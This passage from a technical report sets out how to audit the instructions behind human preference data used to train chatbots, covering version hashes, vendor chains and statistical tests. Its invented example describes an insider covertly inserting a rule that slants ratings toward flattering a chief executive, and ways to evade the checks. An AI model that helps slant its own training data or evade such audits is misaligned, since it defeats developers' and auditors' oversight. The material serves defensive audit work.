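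Raters' privacy is a more serious concern. The hash contains nothing personal, but the fields around it show when a particular person worked and how often they opened the guideline. Replacing names with codes does little to protect people in small groups. Of the 21 raters who answered OpenAI's voluntary survey in 2020, 5% were Serbian, 5% Turkish and 5% British, or about one person each. Adding nationality to each record would have identified them to any colleague. A manifest that included a reviewer's feedback to one rater would also identify that rater, because its hash would be unique to them.

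Most of this is manageable. The vendor can keep the list of names, give raters new codes for each project, and store personal feedback in a separate file. The auditor rarely needs to know the exact minute a comparison was made, except around a guideline revision. Only the root of the day's tree has to leave the company, and it reveals nothing about any individual.

The log can also reveal commercial information. Birkholz and colleagues allow issuers to register a hash in place of a text too sensitive to send, but they warn that an analyst could still learn from metadata the order in which somebody built, signed and uploaded things. A rival might notice, for example, that a guideline was revised twelve times in the week before a product launch. A developer can avoid this by logging one root every evening, whether or not anything has changed. New instructions then have to wait until the next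 morning, which seems a minor drawback except in an emergency.

The strongest objection is that people will read too much into the verification. If a company announced that its labeling guidelines were "cryptographically verified", many readers would think somebody had found them fair. But the hash would match even if the guidelines required raters to favour the company in every answer. Vague wording in an attestation would make this misunderstanding worse, so the attestation should name the hashes that the auditor checked, state that the registered texts match the files the software served, and leave any judgment of those texts to a separate paragraph.

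Storing a hash of the guideline version with each comparison lets an auditor who finds a slanted sentence in a guideline identify which comparisons to discard. It also lets an auditor who finds slanted comparisons identify the text raters were using. The hash adds about 32 bytes per comparison.

### What existing tools and standards record

Labeling platforms already attach data to each item automatically. The sample record in *Item JSON Format*, part of the labeling company Dataloop's documentation, begins with an ID for the item and another for its dataset. A dataset ID is comparable to OpenAI's batch field. It can lead to the right instructions if somebody has linked the dataset to a version and kept the link up to date. A developer choosing a platform should ask whether it can serve the instructions and write their hash into the export.

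Croissant, a format for describing machine-learning datasets, comes closer to a common standard. MLCommons, an industry consortium, developed it, and the NeurIPS conference began requiring it for dataset submissions in 2025, according to *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025). MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) adds fields for responsible AI, including the labeling platform, the number of labels per item and the raters' demographics. A single free-text field covers how people produced the labels. None of the added fields is for the version of the instructions, although the specification does expect some labeling information for individual records.

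MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) provides most of what a developer needs to bind each comparison to a guideline version. It gives the whole dataset one version number and strongly recommends a SHA-256 hash for each file. Dataset authors can define their own fields, and a field in one table can refer to a row in another. In one example, a table of film ratings refers to a table of films by ID. A developer could define an instruction hash in its table of comparisons and have it refer to the version register in the same way, without a change to the standard.

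The format also handles data that keeps arriving. MLCommons advises against publishing a hash for a file that will still change, since the hash would soon be out of date. One of its examples avoids this by writing a new file of stock prices each day and leaving it unchanged afterwards. Daily files of comparisons would suit a log that receives one root each evening.

Free text is a poor substitute for such a field. Winata and colleagues compared five schemes for documenting datasets and judged that only two, BetterBench and their own, cover the guidelines given to annotators. They also had experts read 100 NeurIPS submissions and record how each dataset was made, with a second expert checking the results. A later review found that 26% of the entries were still wrong, often because the experts had mistaken human labels for model labels. If specialists misread such basic facts in a paper, an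 auditor shouldn't have to reconstruct a guideline's history from prose.

Certificate transparency was built for website certificates, but Laurie and colleagues note that the mechanism could log any kind of data. SCITT is even more general and needs less adapting. An issuer can register many statements about the same product under one identifier, so all the versions of a guideline would appear together. The log's operator can also set a policy that rejects entries without a named approver, though this wouldn't show whether the approver had read the text.

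AIBoMGen, a training provenance system, signs hashes from the training process, so a developer could show that a model trained on a particular dataset file. If each comparison in the file carries an instruction hash, the auditor can trace the model back to the guideline. The weak point is the filtering between collection and training. A developer might collect 100,000 comparisons and train on 90,000, and an insider could choose which 10,000 to drop. The developer therefore has to list the dropped records and the reason for each, or the auditor can't tell an ordinary quality filter from a slanted one.

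None of these documents names a developer that attaches a hash or version number of its instructions to each comparison. They are mostly specifications and research papers, and none surveys AI companies' internal labeling systems, so some company may well do this already without having published it.

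## Getting a complete declaration from vendors and subcontractors

A hash on each comparison covers the files that the labeling software shows to raters. In many projects a vendor runs that software, keeps the files and manages the raters, so the developer knows only what the vendor reports. The vendor may also use subcontractors, and none of these companies has much reason to record everything it tells raters.

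### Where instructions can change on the way to the rater

In OpenAI's Project Lily, contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and score alternative replies from one to seven. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation, reported that hundreds of people do this work. According to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, Mercor organizes the work through a recruiting firm, Crossing Hurdles. At least two companies therefore stand between OpenAI and the rater.

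A vendor may also recruit raters through other companies. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found that GlobalLogic, which rates answers for Google, employs some workers directly and others through at least seven staffing firms. Surge AI recruits raters through a subsidiary platform, DataAnnotation.Tech.

Instructions can change at every point in such a chain, and at most of them the developer can later say that it had no part in the change:

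| Who | What they can change | What the developer could say |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's project managers | Summaries, translations, extra rules | "The vendor wrote that without us" |
| Subsidiary platform | Entry tests, task screens, time limits | "We have no contract with the platform" |
| Staffing firm or recruiter | Advice to applicants, grounds for dismissal | "We didn't know this firm was involved" |
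| Reviewers | Feedback, unwritten standards | "That was one reviewer's opinion" |
| Other raters | Tips in private chats | "Nobody gave that instruction" |

Any of these statements could be true, which is what makes them hard to audit.

Raters often can't trace the chain up to the developer either. Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive* reports that job listings very often omit the final client and give the project a nickname. A rater who spent six months comparing answers from a developer's model might honestly tell an auditor that they had never heard of the company. The developer should therefore give the auditor every project nickname that each vendor and subcontractor used.

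### Scale AI's public documents

In June 2025 Business Insider reported that the vendor Scale AI had been managing client projects in public Google Docs. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) summarizes the findings. The reporters reviewed 85 documents, thousands of pages in all. Anyone with the link could open these files and edit some of them. At least seven of the documents were confidential manuals for Google, which described problems with its chatbot Bard and gave contractors guidance on addressing them.

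Ticong doesn't specify whether the manuals were among the editable files, and mentions no tampering. But if raters worked from an editable manual, anyone with the link could have quietly changed it, and any contractor could have forwarded the link. Google Docs normally keeps an edit history, but it can't identify someone who edits without signing in.

Scale said that it was investigating and had disabled public sharing from the systems it manages. That should keep strangers out in future. Scale would have to compare each file's edit history with the dates of the labels to find out what raters had read before.

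Contractors called the arrangement "incredibly janky", but a vendor in a hurry would use it because every rater can see a new rule as soon as a manager types it into the shared document. Any safer system has to be nearly as fast, or team leads will go back to sharing links.

### Two documents from Surge AI

*Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (Blum, 2025) describes an 83-page guideline called "Updated Safety Guidance", which Surge had also left open to anyone with the link. Surge last updated it on July 16, 2024. The introduction told raters that most of the changes let chatbots do "MORE than we allowed them to do before", so an earlier version must have been stricter.

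One rule required the chatbot to refuse the question "how do I break into an office building?" but answer "how do people break into office buildings?" in general terms. If the earlier version required it to refuse both, the update would have reversed raters' choices on the second question.

Surge took the document down and told Blum that it was "several years old" and purely for internal research. The document is dated July 2024, but the stated age could still be right if Surge wrote most of the text earlier and someone made a small change that month. The purpose is harder to judge. Surge's statement refers to "our models", which might mean models it trained for its own experiments, but Blum describes the text as guidelines for contract workers who train chatbots. Futurism's retelling names Anthropic's Claude as one of the models that Surge's contractors work on, while Blum names Google and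 OpenAI as clients. Neither article shows that any of the three companies used labels made under this guideline. Without a version register, outsiders can't tell how many comparisons, if any, were made under it.

A week later Business Insider reported on another open Surge file, a spreadsheet for work on Anthropic's models. According to the story, as quoted in beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*, the spreadsheet listed websites that workers could use, including Bloomberg and the New England Journal of Medicine, and others they could not, including The New York Times and Reddit. An Anthropic spokesperson said a vendor had created it "without our involvement" and that Anthropic had not known it existed. Surge declined to comment on this point.

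The spreadsheet was about which sources to use, not which answers to prefer, but a model fine-tuned on the resulting material may well learn to favor some publications and avoid others. If Anthropic's account is right, it could have declared every instruction it knew of and still left this one out in good faith. If a declaration covers only what the developer knows, the developer has a reason not to ask its vendors what instructions they gave. The wording should cover instructions from the developer "or any company working for it", and each of those companies should sign its own statement.

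### OpenAI's contractors in 2026

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on further internal documents and interviews with three contractors. According to one document, a project can include more than ten thousand people. Another sets rules for reviewers who check whether raters have used AI. Reviewers may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly, or rely on AI-detection software. They also may not tell a rater why they suspect AI use, because "it is easier for them to hide if they know what you look for."

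It is reasonable to keep the reviewers' rules secret from raters, much like keeping the answer key to an entry test from applicants. But raters can still guess the rules from who gets dismissed, and change their behaviour. Very fast work is one of the warning signs, and a rater who suspects this may finish a task in two minutes and submit it after ten. The timestamps would mislead an auditor checking whether raters had enough time. The auditor therefore needs the reviewers' rules, even if raters never see them.

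One contractor told Cox that people use AI "all the time" and lose their jobs for it all the time, though this is an impression rather than a measured rate. Version records can't show when this happens. If a rater pastes two answers into a chatbot and asks which is better, the choice reflects the chatbot's preferences. Unless the rater also pasted in the guideline, no declared instruction governed that comparison, yet its record carries the correct hash.

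Mercor said that its contracts ban the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches using them. Its statement doesn't cover the comparisons that person has already delivered. A declaration should state how many comparisons came from raters whom the vendor later removed for this reason, and whether the developer dropped those comparisons.

IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes a fourth contractor, who admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating. The contractor had worked on models for various AI companies, so the admission may not concern OpenAI's data.

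The arithmetic partly supports that doubt. Suppose raters who follow the guideline pick the answer it favours 80% of the time, which gives a reward gap of about 1.39 under the Bradley-Terry formula. If a tenth of raters choose at random instead, the rate falls to 77% and the gap to about 1.21. If the same tenth reverse every choice, the rate falls to 74% and the gap to about 1.05. The reward model still learns the right preference, but more weakly. Reversing the preference would take a coordinated group, or a class of prompts that only a few people rate.

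### What raters report about unclear rules

In Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, a Project Lily reviewer said that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. The communications expert whom Bianet calls Victoria worked on a project where team leads rarely answered questions about shifting guidelines, and some put "No DMs!" on their profiles. Workers worried that they could lose the job if they missed a midnight update. Raters who can't get an answer from a lead will probably settle on a rule among themselves.

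AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and found unclear evaluation metrics, among other problems. Most respondents (87%) said they regularly got tasks they lacked adequate training for. More than half of those with an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately.

The researchers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The sample also includes content moderators and people who rate search results. The percentages therefore shouldn't be read as rates among raters of frontier chatbots, but they give an auditor good reason to doubt a vendor's assurance that its raters understood the guideline.

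Respondents had worked for their current employer for a median of one year. When an auditor examines a batch from two years ago, many of its raters will have left, so the vendor needs to keep contact details for former raters as well as current ones.

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor confirmed a security breach in spring 2026. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the breach may have exposed company and user data, and names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as customers. The attackers got in through a poisoned update to LiteLLM, an open-source software library. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) adds that the attack may have exposed AI companies' training methods, that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations.

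These accounts describe theft and exposure, and none mentions altered instructions. They matter here because when a client suspends a vendor, the vendor's staff move to other projects and the client may lose access to the vendor's systems. A developer that planned to collect the instruction records at the end of the contract could then have nobody left to supply them.

### Contract terms that reach every subcontractor

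The developer's contract with a vendor is the natural place to start, because the developer has no direct hold over anyone further down. It should include these terms:

- "Instructions" means the whole instruction set, not just the guideline.
- The vendor enters every summary, translation and added rule in the version register before raters see it.
- The vendor names all its subcontractors and puts the same terms in each subcontract.
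- The vendor hands over its instruction records with each batch.
- The auditor may inspect the vendor's files and talk to raters without the vendor present.
- Nobody may penalize a rater for reporting an instruction to the auditor.

Vendors could attach a one-page cover sheet to each batch, listing the companies and languages involved, the instruction hashes, and the number of raters removed for misconduct. Shapiro proposed something similar for academic papers whose authors use crowdworkers to label training data, with the aim of improving how those workers are treated.

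When a vendor collects comparisons under an unregistered instruction, a developer would do better to waive the penalty if the vendor reports the lapse within a few days, and to charge it if somebody else discovers the lapse. Always refusing to pay for those comparisons would give vendors a strong reason to hide the instruction.

These terms take up lawyers' time and probably raise the price of each comparison, since vendors will charge for the record-keeping. Vendors will also object that their list of subcontractors is valuable to rivals, and that because they reuse guidelines across clients, showing their files to one developer's auditor would expose another developer's material. Both concerns are fair, but the vendor can give the list to the auditor alone and remove other clients' names from the files before an inspection.

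The terms fail if nobody enforces them. A staffing firm three contracts removed from the developer may sign the clause and forget it, and a developer that would rather not know may never use its inspection rights. The auditor should ask when the developer last inspected a subcontractor and what it found.

### One source for the text, and a signature on each version

If a revision passes through three companies, and each passes on the right text 95% of the time, raters at the end of the chain get the right text only about 86% of the time. These errors disappear if raters open the text directly from a source the developer controls. Vendors can read the files there and propose changes, but can't edit them. Translations, slides and FAQs belong in the same place.

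Hosting the text means managing accounts for perhaps ten thousand people, and an outage stops work at every vendor at once. Vendors will mainly object to the delay. Raters ask questions all day, and a team lead can't keep them working while waiting for an answer from a developer in another time zone. The developer could let leads publish urgent rulings immediately under their own names. Each ruling would lapse after 48 hours unless the developer approved it, but would stay in the register either way.

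One edit to a central source can reach everyone, as it did with the shared file in the invented example, so the software still has to check each file against the log. Central hosting also can't stop raters from working from saved copies or their own notes.

A vendor's signature adds a person outside the developer who can be asked about each version. When raters start on a new text, a named manager at the vendor could sign a statement like this:

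> Our English-language raters began using the instruction set with hash 7be1…c40a on March 9. We asked every team lead and subcontractor on the project whether they had given these raters any other instructions on how to choose. Apart from the items listed below, none had.

In the invented example, North would have signed for the file it received. That file's hash is not in the log, so the mismatch would have been noticed that day. In the Anthropic case, Surge would have had to list the website spreadsheet or sign a false statement. Anthropic could then have shown who was responsible, and an auditor could have checked whether Anthropic had read the list.

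TransPerfect reported 70 updates a year. At that rate, a vendor and its seven subcontractors would need 560 signatures a year if each company signed for every update, and managers would soon sign without reading. Software can instead confirm that each company received each version, so managers would sign the wider statement only once a month and at the end of each batch.

Vendors will be reluctant to vouch for every remark a team lead makes, so the sample statement describes whom the manager asked, which the manager can know. The statement is still only as reliable as the answers, and a team lead who gave an improper instruction may well not admit it.

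### Receipts that raters keep

The developer and vendor hold the records described so far, so people at those companies could alter or lose them. Receipts would give raters their own copies, stored in thousands of inboxes that an insider couldn't alter even if they managed to rewrite a company database. A receipt could be a weekly email with the project's nickname, the dates worked, the instruction hashes and a plain list of the documents served.

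Receipts also make it possible to detect instructions given to only a few raters. If 40 raters on a project of 2,000 got a special version of the guideline, their receipts would carry a different hash. Two raters who compared receipts could notice the difference, though neither could work out the text from the hash.

Sending the emails takes little effort, and a list of files and hashes is enough. Regular screenshots would prove what was on the rater's screen, but they may also capture a rater's bank account or medical results along with the guideline. Such records can leak. Bindley (2026) writes in *USA*, a Wall Street Journal report, that by late April Mercor faced at least seven class-action suits, and that the breach had allegedly exposed recorded interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. *Engineered Precarities* (GIZ, 2026), a German development agency's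 report that draws on more than 35 expert interviews, lists intrusive monitoring among the strains of data work.

Vendors may have a legal worry they are less likely to mention. Several face claims that they wrongly treat employees as independent contractors, and Bianet reports that Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million in a settlement that covered such a claim. How closely a company directs the work often matters in these disputes, so a weekly list of the rules a rater had to follow would be useful evidence for the rater's lawyer. This worry may explain a good deal of vendors' resistance, but it is a poor reason to deny raters a record of their own instructions.

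A receipt omits anything that the hashes it lists don't cover. It also doesn't show how carefully a rater worked, since a rater who chose at random all week would get the same email as a careful one.

### A channel for reporting unlisted instructions

When an instruction isn't written down, raters are the only people certain to know about it. The auditor should run a reporting channel that neither the vendor nor the developer can read, and use it to ask raters a narrow question, such as whether anyone has told them to prefer an answer for a reason that isn't in the listed documents. A general invitation to raise concerns would mostly bring in complaints about pay, which deserve attention but are outside the scope of this audit.

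Even a low reporting rate can expose an instruction that many people saw. If each rater has a 1% chance of reporting a slanted sentence, and they decide independently, 300 raters give a 95% chance of at least one report, while 20 raters give only 18%. The reporting channel is therefore much more likely to expose a slanted sentence in the main guideline than one in a message to a small team. The real chances are probably lower, because fear of reporting tends to spread through a whole team, so raters don't decide independently.

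Raters have reasons to be afraid of reporting an instruction. The Scale files included the names of contractors who had been "mistakenly banned", so a rater can lose work through no fault of their own. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. If only five people saw an instruction, the vendor can guess who reported it as soon as the auditor asks about it. Before asking, the auditor should look for the same instruction in files or in interviews with other raters, so that the question doesn't point to one person.

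Staff time is the main expense. If 1% of ten thousand raters write in each month, somebody has to read 100 reports and check the serious ones against the register. Vendors will object that dismissed workers may invent instructions out of spite. Some workers might, so the auditor should treat a report only as a reason to investigate.

Confidentiality agreements can keep raters from using the channel at all. Tech Policy Press reports that workers often have to sign one when they accept a task. *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence* (Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee, 2025) argues that technology companies use these agreements to silence data workers through fear and self-censorship. A rater who has signed a blanket agreement can't be expected to work out whether it bars them from talking to an auditor.

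The remedy is a short written release, in the rater's own language, that allows them to tell the auditor anything about how they were instructed. It should cover former raters too, and should not require raters to notify their employer. Drafting it costs almost nothing. Vendors will worry that raters will treat it as permission to talk to journalists or rivals, so the release should name the auditor and leave other confidentiality duties in place.

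Every company in the chain has to sign a release, because the developer can't waive promises that raters made to a vendor or staffing firm. If one refuses, the developer can leave that company's comparisons out of training, or list them in the declaration and state that it could not confirm their instructions.

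## Testing the declaration against the preference data

Even if every vendor has signed a statement, raters' choices may not have come from the declared instructions. An auditor can check this against the comparisons themselves, in four steps:

1. Match the hash on every record to the version register.
2. Draw a sample of records and compare them with independent evidence of what the raters saw.
3. Infer which rules the choices follow, and compare those with the declared rules.
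4. Look for sudden changes in the choices that no registered revision explains.

The hash check comes first because it is quick and exact. Inferring rules takes judgment and often gives ambiguous results, so an auditor who started there could spend weeks on a problem that the hash check would have resolved in a minute.

### Matching every record by machine

A script can check all 100,000 records in the invented batch. For each one, it checks the hash and the log's timestamp, and confirms that the version of the instructions was in effect at that vendor and in that language. It then compares the records with the training set to find any comparison that entered training without a record, and any recorded comparison that never reached the training set.

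Some records will fail for innocent reasons. For example, a rater may have left a task open overnight and submitted it after a new version of the instructions took effect. The auditor should sort the failures by date, vendor and topic before asking about them. Twenty failures scattered over two months suggest a software fault, but if all twenty concern one company, the auditor needs a better explanation.

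This step alone exposes the undisclosed edit in the invented example. The remaining steps matter if someone has bypassed the hash check. Suppose the insider also controls the labeling software, which shows raters the altered file but records the hash of the unaltered version 4.1. All 100,000 records would then pass the hash check.

### Sampling records and checking what raters saw

The auditor next picks records at random and looks for evidence that doesn't come from the labeling software. Rater receipts are of limited use if that software generates them, because they will repeat any false hash in the record, though they would still reveal later changes to the database. A screen capture or a rater's saved copy of the guideline is much better evidence.

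Interviews with raters are weaker evidence because people forget. The auditor should first ask raters what rules they remember on several topics, then show them the registered text and ask whether anything is missing. Showing the text first would prompt raters to agree with it.

The sample size depends on how small a problem the auditor wants to rule out. If a share p of all records is mismatched, the chance that n random records include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring that chance down to 5%, the auditor needs

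n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, the formula gives 298.1, so the auditor needs 299 records. For p = 0.5%, it gives 597.6, or 598 records. If the auditor checks 299 records and finds no mismatch, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the records in the batch are mismatched, because if 1% or more were, a sample of this size would include at least one mismatch at least 95% of the time. The size of the batch hardly matters, so 299 records are enough for a million comparisons too.

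The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every mismatch in the sample. If the evidence reveals only half of them, the auditor needs 598 records to support the 1% claim. Records with no evidence don't count towards the sample size. An auditor who asks about 299 records and gets screen captures for 200 can only rule out a mismatch rate of 1.5% or more, and should ask why the other 99 are missing.

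An auditor who finds one mismatch could still support the 1% claim statistically by checking 473 records in total and finding no others. But the mismatch would need an explanation, because being rare doesn't make an unregistered instruction acceptable.

Random sampling works very well in the invented example because the altered file reached every rater, so a single complete screen capture would reveal the extra sentence. A more careful insider would leave the file alone and have the software show a short note about praising the chief executive beside only the 500 prompts that concern her. Those prompts are 0.5% of the batch, so a random sample of 299 would miss all of them 22% of the time, and a sample of 598 would miss them about 5% of the time.

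The auditor should therefore also sample by topic. If the note appeared beside all 500 prompts on a topic, one record would be enough. If only some raters saw it and it affected 50 of the 500, the auditor would need 29 records. Checking ten sensitive topics this way would take 290 records, slightly fewer than the general sample. The auditor should choose the topics without telling the developer, and search for nicknames and product names as well as the obvious terms.

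Instructions can also differ between raters. If 40 of a project's 2,000 raters got a special version, a sample of 299 records from only 30 raters would probably include none of the 40. A sample of one record from each of 149 randomly chosen raters would include at least one of them with 95% probability.

### Why choices don't reveal their reasons

If no one kept a screen capture and the raters have forgotten the note, the auditor has only the raters' choices to work with. These are hard to interpret because two answers usually differ in many ways at once. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the student wanted small classes, not a name that comes earlier in the alphabet. A standard preference model lacks this common sense and treats both explanations as equally plausible.

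A rater who chose an answer that praises the chief executive may have done so because it was also longer, more polite or better organized than the alternative. A short list of such qualities won't cover every difference between answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model name 15 dimensions on which chatbot answers differ, and these captured only about 6% of the variation between answers. Similar lists for moral dilemmas, films and wines captured 14–17%.

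### Inferring rules from a whole batch

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, turn constitutional AI around by starting with the choices and working back to a list of principles. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model reads each comparison with the rater's choice and proposes rules that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Software groups rules with similar meanings.
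3. It keeps one rule from each group.
4. The language model applies each remaining rule to the comparisons, and the software counts how often the rule agrees with the raters, disagrees or isn't relevant.
5. The software discards unhelpful rules and ranks the others by how many more choices they get right than wrong.

The researchers first tested this on 30 artificial comparisons that followed three known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs. The inferred rules often closely matched the real ones. They then reversed all the human choices taken from a public dataset, so that a model's default judgments would predict them poorly. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices unaided, and 66% with rules inferred from 65 other comparisons. This is encouraging for an auditor, since a slanted guideline may also push raters towards choices that a language model wouldn't make.

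However, the method would miss the edit if it were run on the full invented batch. By default, it discards any rule that is relevant to less than 10% of the data, and the rule about the chief executive is relevant to 0.5%. Lowering the limit that far would let through many trivial rules. The auditor would do better to run the method on the 500 comparisons alone. A rule favouring praise would then match about 80% of the choices and probably come near the top of the list.

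Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, start with the answers instead of asking a model to guess at reasons. They convert each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other in each pair. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder describes each difference using, typically, four of 32 possible features. A language model names each feature from five pairs where it is strong. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

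Across seven datasets, these features predicted choices with an average score of 0.672, where guessing scores 0.5. A reward model, which can use anything in the text, scored 0.766. The method found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, including some that a developer would want to know about. For example, on the public site LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the answer that beat the refusal was often unsafe.

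The method would probably miss the edit too. With 32 features for 100,000 comparisons, a topic that makes up 0.5% of them is unlikely to get its own feature. The method also uses only the answers, not the prompts, so praise for the chief executive might be captured only as part of a broader feature, such as an optimistic tone. Using 128 features on one dataset produced 72 distinct ones instead of 24, but even 72 is few for a batch that covers every subject users ask about.

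The method is more useful for checking whether a declared rule could have had a detectable effect on raters' choices. Movva and colleagues point out that a dataset can't be used to measure a preference for a quality if the two answers never differ in it. For example, if both answers name a source in nearly every medical pair, or neither does, the choices can't show whether raters followed version 4.1's rule on sources.

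To find what values a dataset contains, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, labeled 6,501 examples by hand using seven values, such as seeking information or justice and rights, and trained a model to label the rest. When they checked 500 of the model's labels, 84% were correct. But the method hardly distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones. In Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, it assigned "wisdom and knowledge" to 33.84% of the chosen answers and 33.71% of the rejected ones. For justice and rights, both figures were 1.76%. The method would therefore reveal almost nothing about the edit, though it could help an auditor notice a change in the mix of prompts.

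### Testing a suspected rule directly

An auditor can also test for a suspected rule directly, without waiting for software to discover it. Movva and colleagues also had a language model mark which of two answers showed a particular quality more strongly, then measured how often raters preferred that answer. An auditor can do the same for praise of the chief executive, criticism of competitors, or any other suspected slant. This needs only a few hundred comparisons on the topic, but it finds only the slants that the auditor thinks of.

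A broader test is to have a model apply the declared guideline to each comparison and study where the raters chose differently. The auditor should expect frequent disagreement. In *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), Amazon researchers compared six ways of writing general rules for such a model, including Inverse Constitutional AI, on four datasets, and none came first on every measure. Even when the researchers kept only those of their own rules that pointed the same way as the raters' choices, models using them matched 68.6% of the choices. At that rate, nearly a third of the choices would look like violations even in an honest dataset.

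The direction of the disagreements is more informative than their number. Suppose the declared guideline gives no reason to prefer either answer in the 500 pairs, so the model picks the flattering one half the time. The model and the raters would then disagree on about 250 pairs with or without the edit. The raters would have picked the flattering answer in about 125 of those pairs without the edit and about 200 with it.

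*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which flags labels that conflict with those on similar prompts. For each comparison, the researchers find 15 others with similar prompts. They show a language model each of these with its label, and measure whether this raises or lowers the probability the model gives the original label. They scored 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF in 9.7 hours on one high-end chip. Another model then judged the flagged comparisons, and confirmed 2.2 times as many errors among them as among randomly chosen ones.

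This method could make the edit's effect worse. Within the batch, raters picked the flattering answer in 400 of the 500 pairs, so those labels are mostly consistent with one another. The other 100 labels would look like errors, and a developer that "corrected" them would strengthen the slant. Adding comparisons from version 4.0 could reveal a conflict between the two periods, but conflicting labels also occur in ordinary datasets, so they aren't evidence of a hidden instruction by themselves.

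An inferred rule is only a correlation, whichever method finds it. Findeis and colleagues say that several lists of rules may explain the same data equally well. Movva and colleagues found that answers emphasizing sustainability were 34 points less likely to win in one dataset. After reading the examples, they concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to what users had asked, although the pattern looks like the result of an instruction to mark such answers down.

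Raters can help narrow down the explanations. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed people the preferences a model had inferred from their choices and let them correct mistakes. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, these corrections improved predictions of later choices. An auditor could likewise show raters an inferred rule and ask whether it was the reason for their choices and, if so, where they learned it.

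A developer can record the reasons for some labels as it creates them. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) describes a labeler that applies a fixed set of rules to recorded attributes of each case and stores the steps that led to each preference. Software checks that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same case, and lists the cases that no rule covers. The paper describes its evaluations as exploratory, and the labeler replaces an AI grader, not a human rater. But a developer that already uses AI graders could adopt this approach, and an auditor could then read the reason for a label instead of inferring it.

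### Changes that no revision explains

In the last step, the auditor plots how often raters chose answers with a given quality on each topic, and uses the register to mark when each revision took effect. Raters should have chosen medical answers with a named source more often once version 4.1 took effect, on March 9 at North and March 11 at South. If their choices didn't change on those dates, they may never have worked from the new text. A change on another topic needs a separate explanation.

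In the invented example, if the topic was equally common under version 4.0, about 400 of that version's 80,000 comparisons would concern the chief executive. Raters picked the flattering answer in 50% of those and in 80% of the 500 later ones. The 30-point difference is more than nine standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Testing many topics requires a stricter threshold. With 1,000 topics, the auditor has to ignore any difference smaller than about 4.1 standard errors to keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5%. The 30-point jump would still stand out, but the auditor would miss a ten-point slant on the same topic because it would be only three standard errors. It is therefore useful to also test a short list of sensitive topics at a lower threshold.

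Even a large jump can have causes other than an instruction:

- **New raters.** Different people read the same word differently. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another, and each may apply their own reading very consistently. The auditor can repeat the analysis using only raters who worked both before and after the jump. If the jump remains, new raters didn't cause it.
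- **New prompts.** If the chief executive was in the news, users may have started asking different questions about her. The auditor should compare choices on similar prompts from before and after the date. This can't rule out the possibility that the news also changed the raters' own opinion of her.
- **A new model.** Raters can only choose between the answers they get. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets whose contributors had the same instruction, to start conversations about values. In one, where the answers came from 21 models, the main differences were in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question at all. In the other, where researchers asked a single model for diverse answers, the differences were more about content. If a new model writes its flattering answers better than its critical ones, raters may prefer them for that reason. Each record names the model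 behind each answer, so the auditor can compare pairs from the same models.
- **Fatigue.** Tired raters probably choose more carelessly, which would pull strong preferences towards an even split. Random choices can't turn an even split into 80%, but a tired rater might also fall into a habit such as picking the longer answer. The auditor can compare choices from the start and end of each shift.

The timing of the jump can also help identify its cause. If the jump came on March 9 at North and March 11 at South, the days each vendor's raters opened the new file, the file is the most likely cause. But if the batch took 25 working days, the two vendors together would have made only about 20 comparisons a day on the chief executive, too few to distinguish March 9 from March 11 with any confidence.

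If the jump remains after these comparisons, an anchor-item test can show whether the registered text produces it. Raters working from a clean copy of version 4.1 should not favour flattering answers, and if they don't, something other than the registered text affected the original choices. The test won't show what it was.

### Grading what the auditor finds

The auditor and the developer should agree on the grades before the work starts, so that nobody can argue about them once the results are known.

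| Grade | What the auditor found | What it warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Every hash matches the register, the sample has no mismatch, and every large change in choices has a known cause | An attestation that names the batches and versions, the sample sizes, the topics tested and the smallest shift the tests could have detected |
| Unexplained | The choices follow an undeclared rule or change suddenly, or evidence is missing, but nobody has found an unregistered instruction | More sampling on that topic, interviews and an anchor-item test. The developer keeps the affected comparisons out of training meanwhile, and the attestation lists them as an exception |
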